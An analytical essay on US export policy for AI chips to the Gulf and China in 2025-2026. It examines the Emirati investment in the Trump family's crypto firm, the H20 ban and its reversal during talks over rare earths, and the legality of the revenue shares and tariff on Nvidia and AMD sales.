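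Once the campus is built, any agreement on frontier AI safety would also need Abu Dhabi's cooperation. Washington could make future chip exports conditional on that cooperation, and the threat would be credible because the Gulf relies on American suppliers. The published terms cover access, reporting and investment, but they do not require the buyers to test models for dangerous abilities or report accidents. Both would have been natural conditions to add when the buyers were so eager for chips.

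### Emirati money in the Trump family's firm

On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company linked to Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm owned mainly by the Trump family. The Wall Street Journal revealed the sale a year later, and World Liberty confirmed it to Weiss, according to *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto* (2026). Two of Tahnoon's associates who signed the contract also held senior positions at G42. The Trump family's companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front. At least $31 million went to the family of Steve Witkoff, a World Liberty co-founder whom Trump had chosen as his Middle East envoy.

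A second deal came in May 2025, two weeks before the chip agreement. MGX, an investment firm under Tahnoon's control, used World Liberty's dollar-linked currency, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Decoder's *NYT* describes this as a $2 billion investment in World Liberty, which overstates World Liberty's gain. World Liberty received dollars for its coins and must return those dollars if the holder redeems the coins, but it keeps the interest until then. At 4%, the interest would be about $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million by Bloomberg's estimate.

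The New York Times investigated the May deals in a September 2025 article, *Anatomy of Two Giant Deals*, interviewing more than 75 people, according to Common Dreams. Mediaite's *NYT Bombshell* says the deals "blurred the lines between personal and government business". The Times found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other.

The White House replied that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that "there are no conflicts of interest". World Liberty called any link to the chip decisions "100% false". In November 2026 Trump said he knew nothing about the firm's Emirati-linked investors, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026).

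The reply about the trust is weak because Eric Trump, one of the children, signed the sale to Tahnoon's company, and his father still benefits when the family's businesses make money. If Trump did not know who the investors were, their money could not have influenced him directly, but it could still have influenced Witkoff or others around the president. Democratic senators Warren and Murphy noted that no ethics official had signed Witkoff's financial disclosure form, though almost two dozen other forms in the White House's database also lacked that signature.

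The Senate Democrats list ten decisions that benefited the UAE after the January investment. They leave out the months when officials held up the chips and the fact that Humain received the same approval as G42 on the same day. The reporting on World Liberty describes no Saudi stake in the firm, so the Saudi approval suggests that officials might well have approved G42's chips without the Emirati money. The comparison is imperfect because the Trump family has had other business in Saudi Arabia. The end of the country quotas, also on the list, helped more than a hundred countries.

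BIS wrote in its July 2026 rule that it intended to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, as ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify. The sentence about MGX is harder to explain than the rest of the rule, because BIS could have rewarded the UAE for its help against Iran without singling out a firm that had done business with the president's family. MGX is also one of the UAE's main investors in AI, so officials had an ordinary reason to name it, but they gave no such reason in the rule.

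People who could benefit from Emirati goodwill were close to decisions worth billions of dollars to the UAE, which is a serious conflict of interest. The evidence does not show that the money changed any of those decisions. The lack of an explicit offer does little to rule that out, since an investor can buy goodwill without asking for anything specific. But the administration also had public reasons to approve the sales, including the promised investments and, by 2026, the UAE's help in a war.

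## The H20 ban, its reversal and the trade talks with China

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and in July it promised to grant the licences. The chip had not changed, but in the meantime the United States and China had been fighting over trade, and Beijing had restricted exports of minerals that American manufacturers needed. By July officials were describing the H20 as part of a bargain over those minerals, although in June they had given Congress a rather different account.

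### From ban to promise

Plans to restrict the H20 predated the dispute over minerals. In January 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, warned the new administration that without export controls, the H20 could help China develop advanced AI, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). Officials had been preparing a control for months when Huang dined at Mar-a-Lago in April, but outsiders could not tell what they would do. The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* describes the administration's signals as mixed.

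The licence requirement of 9 April fitted its stated purpose well. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), it covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. The October 2023 limits had used neither measure. The government told Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, where thousands of linked processors work on one problem, such as simulating a nuclear explosion. Such a machine depends heavily on fast links. The Commerce Department confirmed that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

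Nvidia's final charge from the ban was $4.5 billion, nearly as much as the $4.6 billion of H20s it sold in the whole quarter (Nvidia, 2025). An administration concerned mainly with Nvidia's profits would not have imposed the ban. The months of preparation and the technical detail also make it unlikely that officials devised it to trade away in negotiations. The timing leaves some doubt, because China had announced its first rare-earth restrictions of the year only five days earlier.

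When Nvidia announced the government's assurance on 14 July, it was still filing its licence applications. Officials had therefore promised the licences before Defense, State and Energy could complete their usual review. Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). They cited a New York Times report that President Trump had decided by the end of his meeting with Huang on 10 July, and inferred that he had not consulted the departments. He could have consulted them earlier, but a review of Nvidia's new applications cannot have shaped his decision.

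### What officials said

Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House AI adviser David Sacks all defended the reversal in interviews on 15 July. Bessent had led the talks with China. Lutnick's remarks to CNBC appear in Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*, and in Investing.com's *Lutnick outlines US trade strategy on China chips, steel tariffs* (2025), and the Democrats' letter quotes his remarks to a Reuters reporter. Export Compliance Daily reported Bessent's and Sacks's remarks to Bloomberg and Bessent's June testimony to Congress. *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) covered a separate CNBC interview with Sacks.

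| Official | How good is the H20? | Why sell it? | Was it part of a trade deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutnick | America's "fourth best" | To get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack" | Yes, "in the trade deals with the magnets" |
| Bessent, June | "A very upper-end chip but not the highest-end" | (He cited the ban as proof of toughness) | No "quid pro quo" |
| Bessent, July | Huawei and others probably have an equivalent | To stop buyers worldwide switching to Chinese chips | Yes, "a negotiating chip" and "part of a mosaic" |
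| Sacks | "A heavily deprecated chip" | To take market share from Huawei | Yes, "part of the overall trade negotiation" |

By July the three men broadly agreed that the H20 was not America's best chip, that selling it would hurt Chinese chipmakers, and that the sale was part of a wider deal with Beijing. Bessent's accounts are the hardest to reconcile with one another. In June, after the London talks, he told Congress that the administration had done "just the opposite" of easing chip controls. In July he said it had used the H20 control as a negotiating chip in those talks. Both statements could be literally true if officials discussed the H20 in London without agreeing to anything, but his June answer would still have given Congress the wrong impression.

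On 12 June Meeks asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether he had approved any controls to give the administration leverage in trade talks. Kessler replied under oath that officials base controls on an assessment of national security and foreign policy. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks wrote that Lutnick and Bessent had since contradicted him. That overstates the conflict, because officials can impose a control for security reasons and later find that the other side will make concessions to have it removed.

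The explanations are also in tension. If Huawei already made an equivalent chip in the numbers China needed, Beijing would have had little reason to give up anything for the H20. Yet Bessent said that each side had things the other wanted. Most likely, Huawei could match the H20 but could not make enough chips, which is consistent with Kessler's June estimate of at most 200,000 that year. In that case, each H20 sold would add to China's total computing power, and the existence of an equivalent would be weak evidence that the sale was harmless.

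The bargain is in similar tension with the dependence argument. Someone who believes that selling H20s keeps Chinese developers on American technology should want to sell them even if China offers nothing in return. They could still accept magnets in exchange, so the two explanations are compatible. But the April ban is then hard to explain, because on this view it damaged American security. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks concluded that the administration had misled the public either in April or in July. The administration may instead have changed its mind, or the officials who wanted the ban may have lost an argument to colleagues who had never wanted it.

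Three senior officials volunteered that a security control had been part of a trade deal, which is good evidence of a bargaining motive. But saying so was also politically useful, because reporters were asking whether Huang had talked Trump into the decision, and a deal for magnets sounds better than a favour to a chipmaker. According to Caixin Global (2025), China's Commerce Ministry had said on 27 June only that it would speed up rare-earth exports and that Washington would lift "certain restrictions" in return, without naming the H20. The promise to Nvidia came more than two weeks later, so it may have been a late addition to the bargain, or a separate decision that officials later described as part of it.

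### How a control acquires a price

Rare earths are a group of metals whose uses include small, powerful magnets for electric motors, missiles and fighter jets. China refines most of the world's supply and makes most of the magnets. New mines and refineries take years to build, so a manufacturer that loses its Chinese supplier may not find another. China's position in magnets is a little like America's in AI chips, and during 2025 each government used its position to put pressure on the other.

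| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs; requires a licence for the H20 | Restricts exports of certain rare earths |
| May and June | Restricts chip-design software and aircraft parts | Promises to speed up rare-earth exports |
| July | Lifts the software restrictions; promises H20 licences | |
| September and October | Extends its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed firms | Widens the rare-earth controls and adds industrial diamonds and battery technology |
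| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiaries rule for a year | Suspends its October controls for a year |
| November 2026 | Extends its suspension to 10 January 2027 | Extends its suspension to 10 January 2027 |

Chip-design software is the simplest example of export controls being traded for concessions. Engineers cannot design an advanced chip without it, and American companies dominate the market. Washington restricted sales to China in the spring, after the Geneva talks, and by 3 July the Commerce Department had told the main suppliers that they could sell again, according to The Strategist. Fortune (2025) described the same pattern for aircraft parts. Lutnick had said in June that China was going to deliver rare earths and then "we'll take down our countermeasures" (Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu, 2025). The word "countermeasures" implies that the government expected to lift these restrictions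 once China gave way, whereas in April officials had told Nvidia that the H20 requirement would last indefinitely.

Once both governments expect such exchanges, US officials considering a new control must take into account which minerals China might withhold in response. This may lead them to shelve controls that they think security requires. They may also be tempted to impose controls that are unnecessary for security so that they can trade them away later. Both effects make the list of controls in force a less reliable guide to what security requires.

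In August Bessent was asked whether the government was putting a price on national security by taking a share of H20 sales. He replied that it could negotiate over this chip because the chip raised no security issue, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Separating security controls from negotiable ones is sensible in principle, but in April the same administration had restricted the H20, saying it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. If officials can decide after the fact that a control never concerned security, Beijing has reason to test whether each control is negotiable.

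### The subsidiaries rule and the reported freeze

The best evidence of bargaining is the suspension of a rule that had little to do with Nvidia. BIS's Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. A listed company could often get round it by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On 30 September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China widened its mineral controls in October, and Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea at the end of that month. On 10 November BIS suspended the September rule for a year.

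The rule had been in force for 41 days, and its suspension let listed companies use their subsidiaries again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) set out the bureau's legal authority but gave no reason for the suspension. Officials did not argue that the loophole was harmless or that keeping it open would make anyone dependent on American technology. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) tied the extension to the truce with Beijing, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that China had extended its own suspension to the same date. Bargaining was almost certainly the decisive motive. The direct effect on AI chips was probably small, because exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to any Chinese company,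 listed or not.

Evidence for a more general freeze is weaker. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that officials had told BIS to avoid tough measures against China while Trump sought a meeting with Xi. If so, the freeze was incomplete, since BIS issued the subsidiaries rule only a month before the two presidents met.

Events in 2026 suggest that the administration tended to delay new controls rather than ban them outright. That autumn officials argued over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent said that Treasury, Defense and State had all wanted to restrict the company but that only Commerce could do it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Sources told Caputo and Curi that Trump had approved curbs on chip sales three times and Lutnick had stalled them (2026, *Lutnick stalled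 curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*). Trump then suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

With that remark, the president said on the record that relations with China may have delayed a security measure. But he was guessing at someone else's reasons, and protecting Nvidia's sales would explain the delay equally well. Commerce and the Justice Department said in a joint statement that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, which is another possible reason for caution.

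Trump's next meeting with Xi did not stop BIS from issuing its rule on remote access, which came out just as he was leaving for Asia, a few days before the two men met in Shenzhen. Afterwards Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Bessent had used the H20 to bargain in 2025 and pressed for curbs on Megaspeed in 2026, so these officials should not be sorted into traders and security hawks.

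### Why Blackwell stayed off the table

The Trump administration did not sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, although China valued them most and Nvidia wanted to sell them. Officials who cared only about striking the best bargain would have offered them. Sacks said in July 2025 that the United States still had a policy of not selling China its state-of-the-art chips, and Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, also ruled out high-end chips, as The Strategist noted. Trump said in August that he might allow a Blackwell with 30% to 50% of its performance removed, but he approved no such sale. The administration still refused in the autumn, when China's mineral controls were at their widest and a concession would have been worth most.

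The commercial and bargaining motives both favoured selling, so something else must have outweighed them, and security is the obvious candidate. But Trump's explanation suggests that the limit is temporary. In November 2026 he said he would allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, when American companies would "have something else", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). This is the sliding scale that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022. Rhodium Group noted the return to this approach soon after the H20 reversal, and asked whether the change would prove a shallow transaction or a lasting shift in policy.

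Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China suggested that the policy shift would last, and that the performance of permitted chips could rise quickly. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so within five months of Lutnick's remark about the fourth-best chip, Trump had raised the speed on offer to China almost sevenfold. The ban on Blackwell chips remained. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, which is 15 times the H20's 2,368 but only 2.3 times the H200's. When officials defend a sale by saying that the chip isn't the best one, they set no fixed limit on what they might sell next.

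### Credibility against minerals

Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, objected to the H20 bargain. He wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls a negotiable part of trade, and that "they have finally succeeded." He also asked why allies should restrict their sales to China if Washington would trade away its own restrictions. Allied restrictions matter because the Netherlands and Japan make much of the machinery China needs to produce advanced chips. Their companies lose sales by following American policy, and their governments would look foolish if Washington then gave up a similar control in exchange for magnets.

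Concessions also risk encouraging Beijing to restrict more minerals. The events of the autumn are consistent with this. Three months after the H20 reversal, China responded to the subsidiaries rule with much broader controls than it had imposed in April, and Washington suspended the rule within weeks. But China might well have responded the same way if the H20 had stayed banned. It had already barred exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, a day after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls and well before anyone offered to trade the H20.

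The reply to these objections is that minerals are a security matter too. Armed forces need rare-earth magnets for missiles and aircraft, gallium for radar and germanium for night-vision equipment. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks conceded part of this point in their letter by calling critical minerals "a known vulnerability" of the American defence industry. An official who cared only about military strength could reasonably give up some control over a less advanced chip to keep weapons factories running. On this view, the bargaining served security, and it is a mistake to treat the commercial and security motives as opposed.

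This is a serious argument, but its strength depends on what each side gave and for how long. A chip delivered to China can work for years, whereas China can stop issuing mineral licences at any time. The exchange is not entirely one-sided, because Washington can also stop issuing chip licences and American companies can stockpile minerals in the meantime. The exchange makes most sense as a way to gain time to build mines, refineries and magnet factories outside China.

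Trading chip access for minerals has not bought Washington much time so far. China's suspension of its October controls now lasts only until 10 January 2027, and its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The presidents' warm meeting in Shenzhen left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Washington may also have less to offer next time. Nvidia said the week of the meeting that it had stopped shipping H200s to China because Beijing restricts their import, and American negotiators will get few minerals in exchange for a chip that China won't accept.

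## Charging chipmakers a share of their China sales

In July 2025 the administration promised Nvidia licences for the H20, but the company had still not shipped any of the chips by early August. Huang visited the White House on 8 August. Three days later President Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD agreed to the same share for the MI308, its AI chip for the Chinese market.

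Trump presented the arrangement as the result of ordinary haggling, saying he had asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down. "We negotiated a little deal," he told reporters, according to Fortune's *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025). He also said he had told Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something," according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*.

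Export Compliance Daily reported that some career staff at BIS, including lawyers, learned of the arrangement from the press. One BIS official said the payment wasn't among the conditions of the licences. The payment therefore probably did not come out of a security review. If the administration had meant the 15% to reflect a risk in the sales, BIS's specialists would have been the obvious people to estimate that risk.

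### What Nvidia owed and what it paid

Early estimates of the government's share relied on Nvidia's sales before the ban. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, the company sold $4.6 billion of H20s and the ban made it hold back another $2.5 billion, so it would otherwise have sold $7.1 billion. A 15% share of that is $1.065 billion, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump's chip deal sets new pay-to-play precedent for U.S. exporters* rounded to $1.1 billion.

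Nvidia expected to sell less than that. In late August it said it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased, according to investingLive's *Nvidia (NVDA) call now*. The government's 15% share would have been $300 million to $750 million. But *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in Nvidia's February 2026 annual report, put H20 revenue under the new licences at only about $60 million, which would have made the government's share about $9 million.

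Nvidia did not pay the expected share of its China sales. In an August 2025 filing quoted by Capital Brief, the company said officials had "expressed an expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. In December 2026 Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, told Congress under oath that he had refused to pay "because there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing", Gooding reported. His testimony doesn't show whether AMD paid.

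Nvidia therefore sold its few H20s without giving the government a share. This suggests that officials would have permitted the sales without a payment, although they may have thought $9 million too little to pursue.

### The constitutional ban on export taxes

The US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The southern states wanted this clause because they depended on exporting crops such as tobacco and rice, and feared that a northern majority in Congress would tax those exports. The ban is absolute, and Congress cannot override it by passing a law.

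The Supreme Court has applied the ban on export taxes strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the company challenged a federal tax it had paid on premiums to foreign insurers for policies covering its exports. The government argued that the tax was lawful because it did not single out exports. The Court ruled for IBM. It left standing an older precedent that treated a tax on insuring exports as a tax on the exports themselves, and it refused to make an exception for general taxes. The 15% share would be harder to defend because it applied only to exports.

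In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a charge on exporters of 0.125% of their cargo's value, which paid for maintaining harbours. The government called the charge a user fee, which the Constitution allows, but the Court held that a genuine fee must roughly match the service the exporter receives, and a cargo's value is a poor measure of how much it uses a harbour. A 15% share of chip revenue, 120 times the harbour rate, has the same defect. BIS does about the same work to review a licence for $10 million of chips as for $1 billion, but the payment would rise from $1.5 million to $150 million.

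The government had one good argument that the Constitution's ban on export taxes didn't cover the H20. The ban applies to articles exported "from any State", but TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia can send them to China without bringing them into the United States. American export controls cover such shipments, but a court might have held that the constitutional ban did not. Even then, the government would have needed a law allowing it to collect the money, and Teter had pointed out that it lacked one.

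### The ban on licence fees and the claim that payment was voluntary

The Export Control Reform Act was another legal obstacle, because it bars fees for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Thea Kendler, who ran export licensing under Biden, told Export Compliance Daily that this made the authority for the payments "murky", even if they were side deals outside the licensing process. On a narrow reading, the Act would forbid charging a company to apply but would not forbid taking a share of its later sales. That reading would largely defeat the ban, since officials could charge nothing for the application and then demand payment for the approval.

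The easiest defence was that Nvidia would be paying voluntarily in return for a favour, so the payment was not a tax. Nvidia had no right to sell controlled chips to China, and it could refuse the deal and give up the sales.

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, American courts generally do not let the government make people give up a constitutional protection to get a benefit, even one the government was free to refuse. Otherwise the government could get round the ban on export taxes by banning a product's export and then selling permission to export it. Courts have mostly developed this doctrine in cases about individual rights and property, so it is uncertain how they would apply it to export licences. Kendler knew of no precedent for the arrangement. Trump made it harder to defend by saying he had asked for the money in exchange for lifting the restriction.

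### Who could sue

An unlawful charge can last for years if nobody can and will challenge it. Federal courts hear cases only from those with a concrete injury that the court can remedy. An exporter that had paid could sue for a refund, but Nvidia had not paid and needed the administration's goodwill for its next licence. Peter Harrell, a former national security official under Biden, did not expect either chipmaker to sue, because both had "agreed" to the deal. He thought other exporters would eventually sue if such charges became routine.

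Shareholders could have sued the companies for giving away revenue, but, as The Philadelphia Inquirer pointed out, they might well prefer 85% of the Chinese revenue to none. Ordinary taxpayers and individual members of Congress can rarely sue over how the executive branch raises money. Industry groups could have supported a challenge, but the Chamber of Commerce and the Semiconductor Industry Association, both critics of Trump's tariffs, issued no statement on the day he confirmed the deal.

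### From 15% to 25%

On December 8, 2025, Trump extended the revenue-sharing policy to a much stronger chip. He announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers and that the government would take 25% of the sales. The same terms applied to AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X.

Huang and Teter later testified about the bargaining. Huang said Trump "started at 50 percent" and that he himself suggested 15%. "And then when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that," Huang said, according to Cameron. Teter remembered Trump "casting around" and asking what would happen to Nvidia's business if he added 5, 10, 15 or 25%. Teter also said Huang told Trump that 25% would make the sales unviable, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026).

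The two accounts differ, but they may describe different conversations or different parts of the same one. According to Evans, Teter said he had spoken to Trump only once as Nvidia's general counsel, at the White House on 3 December, so Teter probably didn't hear all of the bargaining. Neither man described Trump basing a rate on the risk of the sales. Teter said the administration wanted more money for the Treasury.

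Huang was probably bargaining when he warned that a 25% share was unviable. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 71% in the year to January 2026. If the H200 earned that margin, Nvidia would have spent 29 cents making each dollar's worth of chips and kept 46 cents after giving the government 25. If the government had taken 50 cents, Nvidia would still have kept 21. This calculation leaves out research costs, and the H200's own margin may have been lower, but Nvidia could easily have afforded the 25% share.

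### The conditions for selling the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the new policy into effect on 15 January 2026. The rule allowed case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they were already on sale in the United States. It required no payment, but it set conditions on how many chips an exporter could send, where a laboratory tested them and who used them in China.

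The limit of half the American volume applies to each product separately, and BIS counts all American shipments since the product went on sale. The H200 had been on the American market for more than a year, so Nvidia started with a large allowance, which grows with each further American sale.

Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. BIS could have made this the toughest condition in the rule by interpreting it strictly. TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on closely related production lines, and demand for Blackwell exceeded supply, so Nvidia could have exported little beyond existing stock and capacity that nobody else wanted. But BIS relies largely on the exporter's own certificate and supporting data, though it says it will routinely check the relevant parts.

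An independent American laboratory must confirm each shipment's performance before it leaves the United States. This guards against an exporter shipping a faster chip than the one on the licence, which would be a cruder version of what happened in 2022 and 2023. The condition requires testing only of the hardware, not of the models that Chinese developers train on it, so it does nothing for AI safety.

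The buyer may not be a military user or let one use the chips remotely. It must describe its physical security and how it screens customers, and Nvidia must give BIS a list of the Chinese and certain other foreign companies that will rent the computing power. Cloud companies and their customers may not share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application without BIS's approval. Taken literally, this would stop a customer from publishing its model for anyone to download, which many leading Chinese developers do.

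These conditions are evidence that security still mattered, since an administration interested only in sales or revenue would have had little reason to impose so many. But Nvidia and its Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, had helped shape the licence terms. Representative Ro Khanna asked Teter about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some of the customer screening only to purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter could not recall the final threshold, but said detailed checks on smaller users might lead cloud companies to reject the terms.

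A $1 billion threshold would exempt nearly every customer. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, a customer could buy 33,000 H200s, enough to train a leading model, and still be under the threshold.

### A tariff on chips that are passing through

The administration still needed a legal way to collect its 25%. On 14 January, the day before the licensing rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain imported AI chips. He used Section 232 of a 1962 law, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. His proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), said that the United States fully makes only about 10% of the chips it needs. It did not mention China or a share of sales.

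White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains how the tariff works with the licensing rule. Case-by-case review is available only for chips exported from the United States after testing there. Nvidia must therefore bring H200s from Taiwan to the United States, and pay the tariff on them there, before sending them to China. Trump exempted chips for American data centres, research, startups, repairs, consumer products, industry and public agencies, so the tariff applies almost only to chips that will be re-exported.

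The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund that normally lets a company reclaim nearly all the duty on goods it imports and then exports. Another way to avoid duty is to keep goods in a foreign-trade zone, a supervised site that customs law treats as outside the country's customs territory, and ship them out from there. BIS's rule requires the laboratory to test chips inside the "customs territory of the United States", which appears to block that route. The phrase is common in trade law, so BIS may not have chosen it for this purpose.

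The tariff applies only to chips within two narrow performance ranges. The first covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory speed between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a memory speed between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second. The table compares the manufacturers' published figures with these ranges and with the limits in the licensing rule.

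| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Within the limits for case-by-case review? | Within the tariff's ranges? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

The ranges match the two chips for which Trump had announced a 25% charge. They leave out the B200 and other Blackwell chips, which made up most of Nvidia's data-centre sales, so the tariff does little to reduce American reliance on imported AI chips. The chips it does cover were bound for China and would not have met American demand. Nvidia could avoid the tariff by making the H200 in the United States, but few companies would set up a new production line for an ageing chip whose export the government could stop at any time.

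The tariff's design fits a revenue motive much better than the security reasons given in the proclamation. White & Case likewise concluded that the tariff appeared to carry out Trump's December announcement. Unlike the H20 arrangement, the tariff gave customs officers a written legal basis for demanding the money.

Sending the chips through the United States also created a new constitutional problem, because it weakened the administration's argument that they had not been exported "from any State". The government can reply that it charges the duty on entry, and that the Constitution allows taxes on imports. A challenger would answer that chips staying in the country are exempt, so the duty is in effect an export tax. Neither *IBM* nor *United States Shoe* settles the question, because neither case concerned an import duty. In *IBM*, however, the Court did let the tax's effect on exports override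 its form.

A company that pays the tariff would have a concrete injury and could sue for a refund in the Court of International Trade, but Nvidia has shown no sign of wanting to. Huang told Congress that he would like a lower rate but appreciated the chance to sell in China. He added that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same 25% on Blackwell chips.

### Should a safe sale need a fee?

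Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said in August 2025 that if the sales endangered national security, the government should prohibit them rather than make money from them. By the same argument, the fee is also unjustified if the sales are safe, because the government then has no security reason to restrict them and so nothing to charge for.

The argument is strong because a payment to the Treasury doesn't change what a chip can do. An H200 trains the same models and serves the same users whether or not Nvidia has paid the 25% share. Bessent had said that the H20 raised no security issue, which let him defend selling it but made it hard to explain why Nvidia should pay to do so.

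However, the argument holds only if every sale is either safe or dangerous, and many are somewhere in between. Governments often tax activities that do some harm, such as polluting, instead of banning them. Suppose each chip sold to China did $5,000 of damage to American security. A $5,000 charge would stop the sales that were worth less than that to the buyer and seller together, and let the others go ahead. A fee could then be better than either a ban or free trade.

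To work in this way, the fee would have to rise with the harm a sale could do, and the 25% tariff doesn't. The H100 calculates as fast as the H200 and falls within the limits for case-by-case review, but its slower memory puts it outside the tariff's ranges, so Nvidia could apply to send China an H100 without owing the tariff. A buyer with close ties to the armed forces would also pay the same rate as a maker of video games. The bargaining, too, suggests that the fee wasn't meant to discourage sales. An official with that aim would welcome a rate that made sales unviable, but Trump twice settled for less than he had first asked.

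Discouraging sales would also conflict with the dependence argument. If Nvidia passed the fee on to its customers, Huawei's chips would look cheaper by comparison. An official who believed the dependence argument could accept a fee that Nvidia absorbed, since it wouldn't discourage buyers, but would have no strategic reason to ask for one.

A fee might instead compensate the country for the risk. Derek Scissors of the conservative American Enterprise Institute told Fortune that risking national security for tax revenue was "effectively the same as cutting the defense budget". His comparison suggests that a fee could be justified if the government spent the money on defences that more than made up for the harm. The $1.1 billion expected from one quarter of H20 sales was more than five times BIS's 2023 budget of $200 million, and could have paid for many more inspectors. But the January proclamation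 set none of the tariff money aside for BIS or the armed forces. Some military advantages are also hard to offset with spending once a rival has gained them.

Political compromise is a more convincing explanation. A person who worked closely with the administration told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the reversal on the H20 came partly from a fight between advisers who wanted to cut China off and others who wanted American companies to sell there. Because a fee would make Nvidia share its gains with the public, Trump could point to a public benefit from allowing the sales and answer the charge that he had done the company a favour. When he announced the H200 decision, he said it would "benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

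The fee gave the advisers who opposed the sales nothing they had wanted. The January rule's volume limit and buyer checks did more to address their concerns, and BIS could have imposed both without charging a fee. The fee is better understood as political cover for the president than as a concession to those advisers.

### How much the money mattered

Trump openly said that he had asked for money in return for lifting a restriction. This is good evidence of a revenue motive, because the admission had no legal advantage and gave his critics evidence of an unlawful tax. The tariff is stronger evidence, because the administration went to considerable trouble to make the payment hard to avoid.

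Revenue is much less likely to have been the reason for allowing the sales. The administration had promised the H20 licences almost a month before Trump announced a fee. Ray Wang, a semiconductor analyst at the Futurum Group, described the 15% as an add-on to the trade truce with China (Gordon, 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*). For the H200, Trump discussed the rate before he announced the sales, so the money could have influenced that decision more. But Huang was already pressing for the sales, and Trump also spoke of jobs and manufacturing.

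The sums were also small for a government that spends about $7 trillion a year. By November 2026 BIS had approved licences for nearly 580,000 H200s. If Nvidia delivered all of them at an assumed $30,000 each and paid the tariff on the full price, they would bring in about $4.4 billion, or 0.06% of a year's federal spending. A president could still value the revenue as a visible win, and Trump may have cared more about the principle of being paid than about the amount.

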